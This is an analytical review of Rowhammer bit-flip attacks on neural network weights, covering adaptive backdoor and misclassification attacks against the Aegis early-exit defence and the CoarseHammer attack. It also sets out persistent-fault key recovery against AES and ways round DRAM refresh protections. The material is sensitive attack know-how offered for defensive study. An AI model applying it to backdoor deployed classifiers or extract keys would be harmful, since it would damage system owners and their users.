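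Accuracy on clean digits was generally high, so the networks were also tested on distorted ones. Compared with ordinary training, training on damaged copies lowered accuracy on the distorted digits by 5 to 10 percentage points in three of the four networks and raised it by 13 points in the fourth. Training on distorted digits gave much better results in all four, which is unsurprising because the test used mostly the same distortions.

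Training on distorted digits also protected better against bit flips than Aegis's method of training on damaged copies of the network. With 50 flips and no knowledge of the exits, ProFlip succeeded 11% to 13% of the time against networks trained on distorted digits and 13% to 22% of the time against those trained with Aegis's method. Saragih and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns more general features from distorted pictures than from the output of a damaged network.

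However, the exact differences deserve little weight. About a tenth of the test digits probably belonged to the attacker's chosen category anyway, so a rate near 10% may mean that the trigger had almost no effect. The coursework also gives no success rate for a network without exits, so it is hard to tell how much protection the exits provided.

Their most important finding is that the digits left the network mainly from the early exits, especially in ResNet32, rather than evenly across all exits. This happens because the first confident candidate answers. If every exit in the earlier six-exit example were confident, exit 1 would answer half the time, exit 2 would answer 30% of the time, and exit 5 and the final layer would never answer. An even spread requires pictures hard enough that the early classifiers are unsure about many of them. Saragih and colleagues call this "a fragile balancing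 act".

The imbalance depends partly on tuning. Wang and colleagues chose *q* and the threshold separately for each collection of pictures. Saragih and colleagues don't mention doing so for MNIST, the one simple collection they used, and they ask for tests on others. But a network in use may receive easier pictures than those its owner used for tuning. An attacker who knows what kind of pictures the network receives could then predict which exits it will use most, even though each draw is random.

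## What happened when attackers of the early-exit defence knew how it worked?

In the first tests of Aegis, the attackers had low success rates, but they planned their flips as if the network's only exit were its final layer. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with adaptive attackers, who know that the earlier exits exist and how the network chooses among them. The same three attacks then succeeded, on average, between 1.7 and 3.3 times as often. Almost everything known about how Aegis performs against adaptive attackers comes from these experiments by its own designers. The worst result for Aegis comes from an attack by other researchers that did not take the exits into account.

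### Attacks that cover every exit

A targeted bit-flip attack searches for the flips that best meet an objective. In TBT, which installs a backdoor, the objective has two parts. Pictures without the trigger should keep their correct category, and pictures with it should get the category the attacker has chosen. The original attack checks both at the final layer alone. The adaptive version adds up the errors at all the exits:

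*total error = error at the final layer + Σ error at exit i*

Wang and colleagues extended TA-LBF and ProFlip in the same way, to lower the total error across the exits. An exit's error is small when its classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. An attacker who gets the total low enough doesn't need to predict the random draw, because whichever exit the network uses gives the wrong answer.

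TBT and TA-LBF change only the network's output layer. Their adaptive versions must also change the output layer of every internal classifier, which takes more flips, but the limit stayed at 50. The VGG16 network for CIFAR-100 has about 15 exits, which leaves roughly three flips for each, whereas the original attacks could use all 50 on one layer.

ProFlip can change any layer, but it tends to concentrate the flips in one. Exits before that layer are unaffected, and if the flips fall inside an internal classifier, only that classifier is damaged. Wang and colleagues ran ProFlip 100 times on the same VGG16 network, each time with 256 randomly chosen pictures, and the search selected different layers in different runs.

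The table compares the original and adaptive attacks. The first eight rows are for TA-LBF, which makes the network misclassify one particular picture, and the last three are averages over all eight networks.

| Attack and network | Fixed exits, original attack | Fixed exits, adaptive attack | Aegis, original attack | Aegis, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-LBF, CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 3.5% | 99.1% | 6.3% | 60.8% |
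| TA-LBF, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 1.1% | 89.3% | 0.3% | 50.3% |
| TA-LBF, CIFAR-100, ResNet32 | 38.0% | 100% | 16.4% | 26.4% |
| TA-LBF, CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 19.4% | 78.2% | 4.4% | 44.8% |
| TA-LBF, STL-10, ResNet32 | 47.7% | 100% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| TA-LBF, STL-10, VGG16 | 0.3% | 89.9% | 2.0% | 26.8% |
| TA-LBF, Tiny ImageNet, ResNet32 | 71.1% | 100% | 20.1% | 16.2% |
| TA-LBF, Tiny ImageNet, VGG16 | 27.2% | 90.4% | 17.3% | 15.0% |
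| TA-LBF, average | 26% | 93% | 10% | 31% |
| TBT, average | 38% | 72% | 17% | 41% |
| ProFlip, average | 53% | 75% | 22% | 37% |

Knowing about the exits helps the attacker greatly in some cases. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, the attacker's chance of success against Aegis rose from about 1 in 300 in the original test to 1 in 2 for the adaptive attacker.

Fixed exits fared much worse, because an attacker targeting one picture can find out where it leaves the network. In all four VGG16 networks, adaptive TA-LBF succeeded more often against fixed exits than against a network with no exits. For Tiny ImageNet, its success rate was 90% with fixed exits and 52% without any. Presumably, the additional classifiers gave the attacker more useful places to make changes, while most pictures still left through only a few of them.

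Adaptive attacks succeeded less often against Aegis than against fixed exits in all 24 comparisons, by between 3 and 90 percentage points. Fixed exits sometimes did slightly better against the original attacks. Choosing exits at random therefore helps most against attackers who know the defence, the group it was designed to stop.

Unlike fixed exits, Aegis also trains its classifiers on a damaged copy of the network, and only the ProFlip tests separate the effect of this training from that of the random draw. Adaptive ProFlip succeeded 75% of the time against fixed exits, 46% against the random draw alone, and 37% against the draw and the training together. The draw accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, the same share as with the original attack. The training prepares the classifiers for damage to the hidden layers, which TBT and TA-LBF don't touch, so the draw probably accounts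 for even more of the improvement against those attacks.

Wang and colleagues also found that, after an adaptive TA-LBF attack on the VGG16 network for CIFAR-100, pictures still left evenly across the network's exits.

The paper's summary says that Aegis reduces attack success five- to tenfold, but this applies only to the original attacks. Compared with an undefended network, Aegis cut the average success of the adaptive attacks by a factor of 2.0 for TBT, 2.6 for TA-LBF and 2.4 for ProFlip. That is still a real obstacle for an attacker who has only one chance, but less of one if the attacker can submit the same picture again and get a new draw. It is hard to tell how much less, because Wang and colleagues report only the overall success rate. A rate of 40% could mean that the attack always works on four pictures in ten, or that it works four times in ten on every picture.

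### Early layers and larger budgets

Wang and colleagues tried one more adaptive attack, which confined ProFlip's changes to the first three hidden layers. Damage there reaches nearly every exit. (TBT and TA-LBF cannot work in these layers because they depend on weights connected directly to the chosen category.)

This attack succeeded 23% to 52% of the time, with an average of 41%, and did better than the ordinary adaptive ProFlip on six of the eight networks. The largest difference was for STL-10 with VGG16, where the success rate rose from 35% to 52%.

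Wang and colleagues nevertheless judged the attack ineffective. Damage in an early layer affects ordinary pictures as well as those with a trigger, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 6 to 28 percentage points, compared with about two for the original ProFlip. An owner who checked the network's accuracy would probably notice. This argument is good for the networks that lost 20 points or more, but weaker for STL-10 with VGG16, where accuracy fell from about 78% to 70%. Many owners have no steady supply of correctly labelled pictures for checking a network in use, and might miss a change of that size.

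For CIFAR-100 with VGG16, Wang and colleagues also raised the budget of the three adaptive attacks to as many as 500 flips. At every budget, the attacks had a lower success rate against Aegis than against the other defences compared, though the paper shows these results only as curves. Its conclusion that Aegis can still "defeat" an attacker with 500 flips is too strong, because the original ProFlip had already reached 58% with that budget on the same network. An attacker who knows about the exits can still use the original attack, so their success rate with 500 flips is at least 58%.

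### How demanding the tests were

Aegis's designers also created the adaptive attacks. They started from the published code for each attack, changed the objective, and kept the other settings, including the recommended limits on how long the search runs. This is a reasonable way to begin, but an adaptive attacker has a harder problem to solve and might need a longer search or different settings. The designers had no strong reason to try either.

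The objective also uses little of what the attacker may know under the threat model. The total error adds up the errors at all exits regardless of how often the network uses each one, and it includes neither the number of candidates *q* nor the confidence threshold. The tests therefore show only what happens when an attacker knows that there are many exits.

The Tiny ImageNet results suggest that the adaptive search did not always find the best flips. Against Aegis, adaptive TA-LBF did worse on this dataset than the original attack, at 16% instead of 20% for ResNet32 and 15% instead of 17% for VGG16. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because they can ignore the extra knowledge. The adaptive attack probably did worse because it spread its 50 flips too thinly over the exits.

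The attack on early layers supports the same conclusion. The ordinary adaptive ProFlip could also target those layers, but it usually had a lower success rate. It either failed to find the better flips or rejected them because they reduced accuracy too much.

Averages for each attack also understate the risk, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best on the target network. An attacker who wanted a backdoor and picked the better of adaptive TBT and adaptive ProFlip for each network would succeed 35% to 58% of the time in Wang and colleagues' results, or 45% on average.

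(One small inconsistency in the paper affects the comparison with undefended networks. For TA-LBF on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, the success rate without a defence is 57.6% in one table and 70.2% in another.)

The limit of 50 flips favours the attacker in some ways and the defender in others. It favours the attacker by assuming that every chosen bit flips. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) found from extensive measurements of memory chips that this is far less realistic than earlier backdoor attacks assumed. Imprecise flips would presumably hinder the adaptive attacks on Aegis more than the original attacks, because the adaptive ones need the right changes in many classifiers at once. No one has yet reported carrying out the adaptive attacks on real memory, and the physical test in the Aegis paper used the original TBT.

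The limit favours the defender because an attacker with more time could exceed it. Making 50 flips took hours on Wang and colleagues' equipment, but the flips persist, so an attacker can keep adding to them. At 100 seconds each, 500 flips would take about 14 hours, and many servers run much longer than that without reloading a network.

### CoarseHammer

CoarseHammer, by Abumandour and colleagues, is an untargeted attack on the few high-precision numbers in a quantised network. It requires less of the attacker than the attacks in the Aegis paper, because the attacker has to know the network's structure but not its weights, and can flip any bits within those numbers.

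In late 2026, Abumandour and colleagues tested the early-exit defence Aegis on a ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10. They attached an internal classifier to each of the network's eight blocks of layers, giving it nine exits including the final layer. They reused the random flips from their tests on the unprotected network, so the attack was not adapted to the defence. In each simulated run, they added flips one at a time until the network's accuracy fell to 11.2%, the score it would get by always choosing the most common category.

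Every run against Aegis reached that level, after a median of 6 flips. Without Aegis, the median was 4.

Next, the researchers gave the defender an advantage by training the classifiers on damage from CoarseHammer's flips. The attack still reduced the network's accuracy to chance in 99% of runs, after a median of 10 flips. That is two and a half times as many as without a defence, but well below the 24 that Wang and colleagues cite as a realistic limit.

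### Why the exits failed together

Most of the numbers that CoarseHammer targets in ResNet18 belong to the first layer and the first two of the eight blocks. The output of the first layer reaches all nine exits, and an error in the second block reaches all of them except the one attached to the first block.

Suppose the network draws three candidate exits for each picture, as Wang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10. If the damage is in the second block, the one undamaged exit is among the candidates a third of the time. Even then, it answers only if its confidence is high enough, which is often not the case so early in the network. As flips accumulate, one is likely to land before that exit too, and then every possible draw leads to a damaged answer, even though the random numbers remain secret.

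The type of damage matters as well. The targeted numbers in these networks are biases, constants that a layer adds to its results. The software stores them as 32-bit integers, so flipping bit *k* changes a bias by

*scale × 2<sup>k</sup>*

with *k* as high as 31, whereas it stops at 7 in an 8-bit weight. One flip in a high bit of a bias can push part of a layer's output to its maximum for every picture, so that it no longer carries any information about what is in the picture. Training on a damaged copy can teach a classifier to tolerate a distorted signal, but it cannot bring back information that never reaches the classifier.

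Limiting the size of each layer's output does not help much either. Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, a defence that does this, on all six of their image and sound networks. CoarseHammer's success rate didn't change, because quantised networks already cap their outputs at nearly the same maximum.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) provides independent evidence that early layers are especially sensitive. They reversed the signs of a few large weights in 48 image classifiers, and choosing weights from the first layers consistently did more damage. In the network ShuffleNetV2, a single sign change within the first ten layers removed 94% of the accuracy, while one in the last ten layers removed 0.01%. They suggest this is because all later layers depend on the basic features that the early ones detect.

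The pattern did not hold for one of the three language models they tested, which was more vulnerable when the changes could be anywhere. They did not test Aegis, and their attack changes ordinary weights instead of biases. But their results make it less likely that CoarseHammer merely found an unusual weakness in ResNet18.

### A gap between two untargeted results

The Aegis paper reported that an untargeted attack needed up to 38.4 times as many flips with the defence as without it, while CoarseHammer needed only 1.5 times as many. Part of the gap arises because 38.4 is the best case, from a ResNet32 network on CIFAR-100. The median over the paper's eight networks was 3.4. For ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, the closest match to the network in the CoarseHammer test, the number of flips rose from 20 to 96, a factor of 4.8.

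The rest probably comes from the choice of attack. Wang and colleagues used the original code of the progressive bit search, which uses only the error at the final layer. The attack therefore ignored most of the defence's exits and resembled what the defence had been trained on. The paper also mentions results for an adaptive untargeted attack, but its table gives only one figure for each network with Aegis and does not distinguish the two cases.

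CoarseHammer also did not take the exits into account, but its targets happened to lie before nearly all of them. Hiding the design of Aegis or the network's weights would not have helped against this attack. In another experiment, without Aegis, Abumandour and colleagues let the network's owner continue training it for 50 rounds while the attack added up to four flips per round. The training changed up to 40% of the 8-bit weights in the networks tested and repaired some of the damage. Even so, 92% of the runs on ResNet18 fell to the accuracy of random guessing, and the network's average accuracy dropped from 95% to 16%.

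The CoarseHammer result for Aegis covers only one network and one image dataset, and the researchers simulated the bit flips instead of producing them in memory. The attack was also untargeted, which puts it outside Aegis's threat model, and an owner would soon notice it.

The simulation is probably not the main weakness. When Abumandour and colleagues attacked the unprotected ResNet18 on a real machine, an average run landed about 14 flips among the targeted numbers, more than the median of 6 or 10 that the attack on Aegis needed. But they had less control over where the flips landed than in the simulation, and they did not run Aegis on the real machine.

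It is less clear whether a targeted attack could exploit the same early layers. ProFlip's changes to the first three layers reached most of the exits, but they lowered accuracy and succeeded only about four times in ten. It seems easy to break all the exits by damaging the early layers, but difficult to make them agree on a chosen answer that way.

### Other assessments from outside

Saragih and colleagues published the only known independent experiments with a targeted attack on Aegis, but their attacker ignored the exits. The results offer some support for training on damaged copies. In three of the four networks, the attack succeeded less often with that training than with ordinary training, but the difference was large in only one, where the success rate was 22% instead of 35%.

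They also tested adversarial examples, which leave the network unchanged and slightly alter every pixel of a picture in the direction that increases the network's error. For the two networks that had learned digits from the start, accuracy at a moderate strength of this attack was 95% and 93% without exits, but 86% and 76% with Aegis. So a defence against damaged weights can make a network easier to fool with altered pictures. Training the exits on distorted digits largely avoided this for ResNet32, where accuracy was 93%, but less so for VGG16, where it was 87%.

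*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes Aegis as only a partial defence that raises the number of bit flips needed to attack a network's weights. The paper's own attack instead flips bits in the compiled program that runs the network. It needs 1.4 flips on average, compared with 12 to 24 for the earlier attacks the paper lists. Aegis could not protect such a program, because the compilers that produce it do not support randomly chosen exits. This limits where Aegis can be used, but it is not evidence about how well Aegis works where it is supported.

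There is no known independent test of a targeted attack designed around Aegis's exits, so the best available figures are the success rates of 10% to 61% that Wang and colleagues measured for their three adaptive attacks. These rates are more likely to be too low than too high for an attacker who can place flips precisely, because the search sometimes did worse than an attack that ignored the exits.

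## Is a random exit the same kind of protection as a random redundant round?

A random exit is only partly the same kind of protection as a random redundant round. Both defences make a random draw that the attacker can't see, which makes it harder to place a fault where it will do damage. But a cipher chip with redundant rounds also compares its copies, while Aegis never checks one exit against another. Wang and colleagues don't liken Aegis to redundant encryption, and Abumandour and colleagues attribute its failure against CoarseHammer to the order of the network's layers, without mentioning ciphers. The comparison is therefore an inference from how the designs work, and neither paper tested it.

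### What the extra results are for

The table sets Aegis beside the scheme of Gierlichs and colleagues, which mixes cipher, redundant and dummy rounds in a random order.

| Property | Random redundant rounds | Random exits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The chip compares the two copies after every cipher round | The network answers from one exit and compares nothing |
| Separation | Each copy has its own working state, but both use the same round function and key | Every exit depends on all the layers before it |
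| Duration of the fault | One encryption, in the attacks the designers analysed | Every input, until the owner reloads the weights |
| The attacker's aim | A key, which has to leak only once | Wrong answers, as often as possible |
| After a failed attempt | The attacker has to cause another fault | The flips are still there, and the next input brings a new draw |

A cipher has exactly one correct output for each input and key, so any difference between two copies proves that something went wrong. Aegis does not compare exits this way because the exits of an undamaged network often disagree, and treating every disagreement as an attack would raise constant false alarms. It instead uses the first candidate exit whose confidence is high enough, but a damaged exit can be wrong with high confidence.

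How long a fault lasts determines whether the attacker has to repeat it. An attacker on a cipher chip needs a new fault for each attempt, and it has to land at the right moment in a newly drawn order of rounds. A bit flip against Aegis takes much longer to cause than a glitch, but the attacker only has to do it once, because the flipped bit stays in place while Aegis draws a new exit for each input.

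A defence that blocks nine attempts in ten also protects a cipher chip and a neural network differently. On the chip, the attacker has to work ten times as long but still gets the whole key, and repairing the chip doesn't make the key secret again. In the network, nine affected inputs in ten still get an acceptable answer, and the harm stops when the owner restores the weights.

The two defences also differ in what a failed attack reveals. A cipher chip that detects errors can count them and shut down, and an infective one leaves the attacker unsure whether the fault was useful. With Aegis, the attacker can submit a picture and see at once whether the model puts it in the intended category. The owner gets no warning, because Aegis doesn't check for damage.

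### Nine equally likely exits

Suppose a network has nine exits and uses each equally often, which is roughly what the tuning of Aegis aims for. A bit flip in the classifier at one exit can affect only the inputs answered there, so it can spoil at most 1/9 of the answers, or about 11%. To affect 8/9 of the answers this way, the attacker would have to damage eight classifiers.

If the flip lands in a layer that feeds eight of the nine exits, it can affect up to 8/9 of the answers, or 89%. Both figures are upper limits, because a damaged exit may still give the right answer. This case is realistic, since most of CoarseHammer's targets in ResNet18 were in layers that feed at least eight of the network's nine exits.

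Adding exits helps only against damage to individual classifiers. If the owner doubled the number of exits to 18 with the same spacing, a flip in one classifier could affect at most 1/18 of the answers, but a flip in the shared layer would still come before 8/9 of the exits (16 of 18).

A chip that runs a cipher round twice and compares the results catches every fault that changes only one result, but misses any that changes both in the same way. An attacker who has spoiled one copy has therefore gained nothing yet. With random exits, damaging one classifier already gives the attacker a share of the answers, and damaging more of them increases that share.

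The random exit in Aegis therefore corresponds to the cipher scheme's random order of rounds, not to its redundancy. Dummy rounds lower the chance that a fault hits the round the attacker wants, and extra exits lower the chance that an input leaves through a damaged classifier. In both cases the chance falls only about as fast as the number of alternatives grows. The cipher scheme's comparison is meant to handle the faults that hit anyway. For those, Aegis has only its training on damaged copies, which doesn't detect errors.

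### An average over inputs is not a chance per query

The 1/9 in the example is a share of all answers, and the chance of a wrong answer may vary from input to input. Easy pictures may nearly always exit before the damage, and difficult ones nearly always after it.

The attack success rates for Aegis have the same ambiguity. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that picture *i* receives the attacker's answer on a single draw. For *n* pictures, the expected success rate is

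*(p₁ + p₂ + … + p<sub>n</sub>) / n*

and many different sets of chances give the same average. The difference matters as soon as somebody submits a picture more than once. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in *m* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>m</sup>*

The adaptive version of TA-LBF succeeded 50.3% of the time against the VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, but this rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. If the attack always works on half the pictures and never on the rest, five attempts succeed on the same half as one attempt. If every picture has an even chance on every draw, five attempts succeed at least once on 97% of the pictures. The published rate is compatible with both cases and with anything between them.

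The repeated experiments in the Aegis paper don't show whether the attack succeeds on the same pictures each time. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 pictures with TA-LBF, each with its own target category. They ran each experiment ten times and report that the success rate varied by less than 2%. Either of two extremes would produce a rate this stable. If the attack always worked on the same half of the pictures, new random draws would not change the rate at all. If every picture had an even chance on each run, the rate would still typically stay within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%, because it is averaged over 1,000 pictures.

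The way the attack works suggests that many pictures would get the attacker's answer on some draws but not others. Adaptive TA-LBF has only 50 flips to spread over many classifiers, so it probably makes only some of them give that answer. Repeating a picture that can leave through several exits would then help the attacker. Damage to an early layer is more likely to produce the same result on every draw. Measuring either effect would require success rates for individual pictures, which the Aegis paper doesn't give.

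How much this matters depends on the attacker's position. An attacker who can repeatedly submit the same picture to an automatic check needs only one success, so what matters is the chance that at least one attempt gets through. The average is the right measure for an attacker who wants a system to misread pictures that other people submit, because that attacker can't control the number of attempts.

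### A table that misleads every copy

Attacks on ciphers usually rely on transient faults. Persistent faults are the one well-studied exception, and the closest cryptographic parallel to damaged weights. *Persistent Fault Analysis on Block Ciphers* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2018) showed how to recover a key after changing a single stored constant. Like a flipped weight, the altered constant stays wrong until the device reloads it.

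The usual target is the table for AES's substitution step. It is public and has 256 entries, and every possible byte value occurs in it exactly once. If a fault changes one entry into another value, the original value disappears from the table and the new one occurs twice. In the last round, the chip takes a value from the table and adds a key byte to it with XOR. So there is also one value that never occurs in the corresponding byte of the ciphertext, and

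*key byte = missing table value ⊕ missing ciphertext value*

In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the missing table value was 99. The first ciphertext byte never took the value 44, so the key byte was 99 ⊕ 44 = 79.

It takes about 1,561 ciphertexts on average for all the other 255 values to appear in one byte. Recovering all 16 bytes of the last round key took an average of 2,281 ciphertexts over 1,000 trials. That is far more ciphertexts than differential fault analysis needs, but the attacker doesn't have to know or choose the plaintexts, or time the fault, which they can cause long before the first encryption. Some chips save energy by switching on their fault sensors only during sensitive operations, so the sensors can miss a fault caused beforehand.

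Zhang and colleagues then tried the attack on several forms of redundancy. The result depended on what the copies shared and on what the chip did after detecting an error.

If two encryptions read the same corrupted table, both make the same mistake and the comparison finds no mismatch, so it doesn't matter how the chip would have responded to one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a laptop with Libgcrypt, a widely used encryption library, after adding a second encryption and a comparison to it. They changed the tables with Rowhammer and needed about 8,200 ciphertexts. Each bit flip took 64 minutes on average, which would be too slow for most attacks that depend on timing but did not prevent this one.

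The figure of 8,200 is high because Libgcrypt uses four separate tables in the last round, not because of the redundancy. Each table serves four of the 16 key bytes, and each group of four took about 2,050 ciphertexts. Separate tables limit how much a fault can affect, much as separate classifiers do in Aegis. But an attacker who alters three of the tables can recover 12 key bytes and find the other four by brute force. An attacker who controls three quarters of a network's answers has no similar way to get the rest.

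**An encryption checked by decrypting it again.** Decryption uses a different table, so here the copies don't share the damaged part and the check does catch wrong ciphertexts. An AES encryption makes 160 lookups in the table, and the chance that it never touches the altered entry is

*(1 − 1/256)<sup>160</sup> ≈ 0.53*

A little over half of the encryptions therefore pass the check. Their ciphertexts are correct, but the telltale value is still missing from them, because the chip withholds every ciphertext that would have contained it. The same selection effect makes ineffective faults useful. The attack needed 4,234 encryptions on average, less than twice as many as without protection.

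If the same check returns a random output after an error, the attacker can no longer tell which ciphertexts are genuine, and the missing value reappears among the random outputs. But it occurs less than half as often as the other values, so it still stands out in a large sample. Narrowing the key to 65,536 candidates took about 9,280 ciphertexts, compared with 1,360 on an unprotected chip.

In the last two tests, Zhang and colleagues only emulated the faults, by rewriting the table in a programmable chip. They also excluded devices that count errors. This matters for the decryption check, where about 47% of the encryptions fail and a counter would reach its limit almost at once. When both copies read the same table, there are no errors to count, so the exclusion makes no difference.

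None of the tested designs used dummy rounds. A random order hides when the chip does its useful work, so it would probably have added little protection against an altered table, which is wrong the whole time. The same goes for damage in a layer that most of Aegis's exits share.

Later work made the attack on ciphers more practical. In *Persistent Fault Attack in Practice* (2020), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used a laser and needed 1,641 ciphertexts on average, without knowing which table entry had changed or its new value. In *Practical Persistent Fault Attacks on AES with Instruction Skip* (2025), Nguyen, Grosso and Cayrel report that a pulse from an electromagnetic probe tends to alter four to six entries of the AES table at once. Soleimany and colleagues had already found a way to handle multiple altered entries in *Practical Multiple Persistent Faults Analysis* (2021). Nguyen, Grosso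 and Cayrel also cite a 2019 result that one persistent fault can break masking, even with many shares, if the masked computation relies on a stored table.

Nguyen and colleagues attacked MbedTLS, an encryption library for small devices that saves storage by building its tables when it starts up. Using a cheap clock glitch to skip one instruction during startup leaves a faulty table in memory for every later encryption. A fault in another stored constant, which AES uses to derive its round keys, did even more damage. They could then recover the key from three pairs of correct and faulty ciphertexts.

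### Checking the part that the copies share

If a faulty shared table can corrupt every copy, it makes sense to check the table itself. Zhang and colleagues recommended a self-test before encryption and a limit on the number of faulty ciphertexts. *A Study of Persistent Fault Analysis* (Caforio and Banik, 2019) proposed a dedicated defence with a low overhead. *BALoo* (Tissot, Bossuet and Grosso, 2023) presented its own defence as the first dedicated to these attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 proposal. Tissot and colleagues built it around the condition the attack depends on, a table that no longer contains every value exactly once, and tested it on AES in software and on a programmable chip.

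A network's weights are harder to check than the AES table. The table is small and public, and it follows a simple rule that a damaged table usually breaks. Weights follow no such rule, so the owner has to record a reference, such as a short signature calculated from the original weights, and repeatedly compare the network with it. Zhang and colleagues had already warned that self-tests easy for a small table become difficult for more complex algorithms.

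Wang and colleagues decided against relying on signature checks because such checks slow the system down, need a trusted program to watch the network continuously, and only report damage without limiting its effect. Aegis needs no trusted monitor and works on any hardware, but damage can go unnoticed for as long as the network runs. The two approaches can be combined, and Wang and colleagues say that Aegis can add protection to systems that already have error-correcting memory.

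A check must also cover the parameters an attacker might change. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defences for network parameters protect only the ordinary weights. HASHTAG, for example, calculates signatures for the layers that a gradient-based search would attack, and one error-correction design leaves out the 32-bit biases, which CoarseHammer targets.

The parallel with ciphers is closest for untargeted attacks of this kind, because neither attacker needs to hit one exact bit. CoarseHammer works with a flip anywhere in a small group of numbers, and persistent fault analysis works with almost any altered entry in the table. A targeted attack also has to make the damaged exits agree on one wrong answer. Persistent fault analysis has no such requirement, since the attacker can use any faulty outputs as long as there are enough to show which value is missing.

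## What happens to bit-flip defences that do rely on secrecy?

Aegis hides only a new random draw for each input. Other bit-flip defences rely on secrets that last longer, such as the workings of a memory chip, the positions of weights in memory, a set of decoys or a key. Attackers have studied memory chips the most, and the workings of those chips did not stay secret.

### A hidden mechanism in the memory chip

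Target row refresh, or TRR, is the usual protection against Rowhammer in DDR4 memory. The chip looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their cells lose enough charge to flip. Each manufacturer built its own version of TRR and kept the details secret.

In 2020, Frigo and colleagues presented TRRespass, an attack that opens many rows in turn instead of one or two. It caused flips in 13 of 42 DDR4 modules. A chip has room to track only a few suspicious rows at a time, so an attacker who uses more can open some of them undetected.

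In 2021, Hassan and colleagues worked out how TRR operated in these chips. They first found rows that reliably lose data after a known time without a refresh. Then they switched off the normal refreshes, accessed other rows and checked whether the data had survived. If it had, TRR must have refreshed that row. By repeating this, they could infer when each design refreshes rows and which rows it selects, although neither is directly visible from outside the chip.

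Attackers did not need that much knowledge. Blacksmith, a program from 2022, tries many irregular access patterns and keeps those that cause flips, without requiring knowledge of how the protection works. *HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that this approach threatened all 40 DDR4 modules tested, from four major vendors. It adds that owners can't easily fix the problem, because TRR is built into the module. In late 2026, Abumandour and colleagues used Blacksmith's patterns on a server whose memory has such protection, and found 20,088 bits they could flip in 64 megabytes of it.

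DDR5, the next generation, held up better at first. In 2024, the ZenHammer attack caused flips in only one of ten DDR5 modules. Phoenix, published in 2025 and presented at a conference in 2026, then reverse-engineered the protection in modules from one manufacturer, SK Hynix. It found periods in which the protection hardly checked for suspicious rows, and caused flips in all 15 modules tested. Secrecy may have helped delay this result, but so may the better design, and nobody has separated their effects.

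Manufacturers also don't document how a computer's memory addresses map to physical rows, which an attacker must know to choose neighbouring rows. For years, researchers have recovered these mappings by timing memory accesses. *Verified DRAM Address Mapping Reverse Engineering with Threshold Sweep* (2026) did so on an embedded device with LPDDR5, a low-power type of memory, using only software and no prior knowledge of how the memory was organised.

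The industry has since moved towards published mechanisms. The DDR5 standard now includes per-row activation counting, in which the chip counts accesses to every row instead of tracking only a few suspicious ones. Publishing a mechanism lets outsiders look for its side effects. *RogueRFM* (2025) attacks refresh management, another mechanism in the standard, to slow down other programs and pass hidden signals between programs. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines similar leaks in Rowhammer defences more generally.

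### A public mechanism with a random refresh

The 2014 study that first described Rowhammer in detail also proposed a defence whose only secret is its random numbers. Whenever a program accesses a row, the memory controller refreshes a neighbouring row with a small probability. The defence doesn't track anything, so an attacker can't overload it with too many rows.

Let *p* be the chance that one access leads to a refresh of a particular neighbour, and *N* the number of accesses needed to flip a bit there. The attack succeeds only if *N* accesses in a row pass without a refresh, which has the probability

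*(1 − p)<sup>N</sup>*

This formula doesn't include the order or timing of the accesses. An attacker who knows *p* and the whole design can do no better than one who doesn't, provided the draws are unpredictable. The guarantee does depend on *N*, which has fallen sharply as memory cells have shrunk.

| Accesses needed for a flip | Chance of no refresh, *p* = 1/1,000 | Chance of no refresh, *p* = 1/500 |
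|---|---|---|
| 139,000 (early DDR3) | 1 in 10<sup>60</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>121</sup> |
| 10,000 (newer DDR4) | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 4,800 (newer low-power memory) | 1 in 122 | 1 in 15,000 |

These chances are for a single attempt, and an attacker can make many attempts a second. A setting that was more than safe for early DDR3 would fail almost at once on the newest chips in the table. But doubling *p* roughly squares the chance of failure, so the defender can restore the margin with more refreshes. This is a far better trade-off than dummy rounds or extra exits offer.

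Later designs put the random choice inside the memory chip, which can refresh extra rows only at certain times. PrIDE, from 2024, selects accesses at random and keeps the selected rows in a short queue until the chip can deal with their neighbours. It manages the queue by rules that ignore the access pattern, because an attacker could exploit any rule that depends on it. MINT, from the same year, decides before each interval which access in it will count. If an interval has room for 73 accesses, each has a 1 in 73 chance. An attacker who accesses a row once per interval for 1,500 intervals then goes unnoticed with a probability of

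*(1 − 1/73)<sup>1500</sup> ≈ 1 in a billion*

All such calculations assume that the defence refreshes the right rows. Abumandour and colleagues point out that defences designed for attacks from adjacent rows fail against hammering from two rows away. The memory controller also needs information about which rows are adjacent inside the chip, which manufacturers often keep secret. *The Price of Secrecy* (2022) argued that hiding the internal layout hurts Rowhammer defences. This secrecy hinders the defender at least as much as the attacker, who can find the neighbouring rows by experiment.

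### Swapping rows at random

Randomised row swapping moves the rows that an attacker is hammering. When a program has accessed a row many times, the memory controller swaps the row's contents with those of a random row in the same bank, a large section of the chip. The attacker's further accesses then go to a new location with different neighbouring rows. The new positions are secret, although the method is public.

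The first version was published in 2022, and within about a year Woo and colleagues had devised an attack that defeats it, called Juggernaut. Moving a row requires accessing it, and when the controller swapped a row again, it first undid the earlier swap, which added accesses at the row's original position. An attacker who knew this could use those accesses as part of the hammering, and so needed fewer correct guesses about where rows had been moved. Woo and colleagues calculated that the attack would break the scheme in under a day.

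The random positions remained unpredictable throughout. The weakness was in work that the chip did only because of the defence, as with the unprotected round counter in the 2014 cipher scheme. Woo and colleagues fixed it with Secure Row-Swap, which avoids the extra accesses. Because the design was published, researchers could find both the attack and the fix before any manufacturer had put the scheme into its products.

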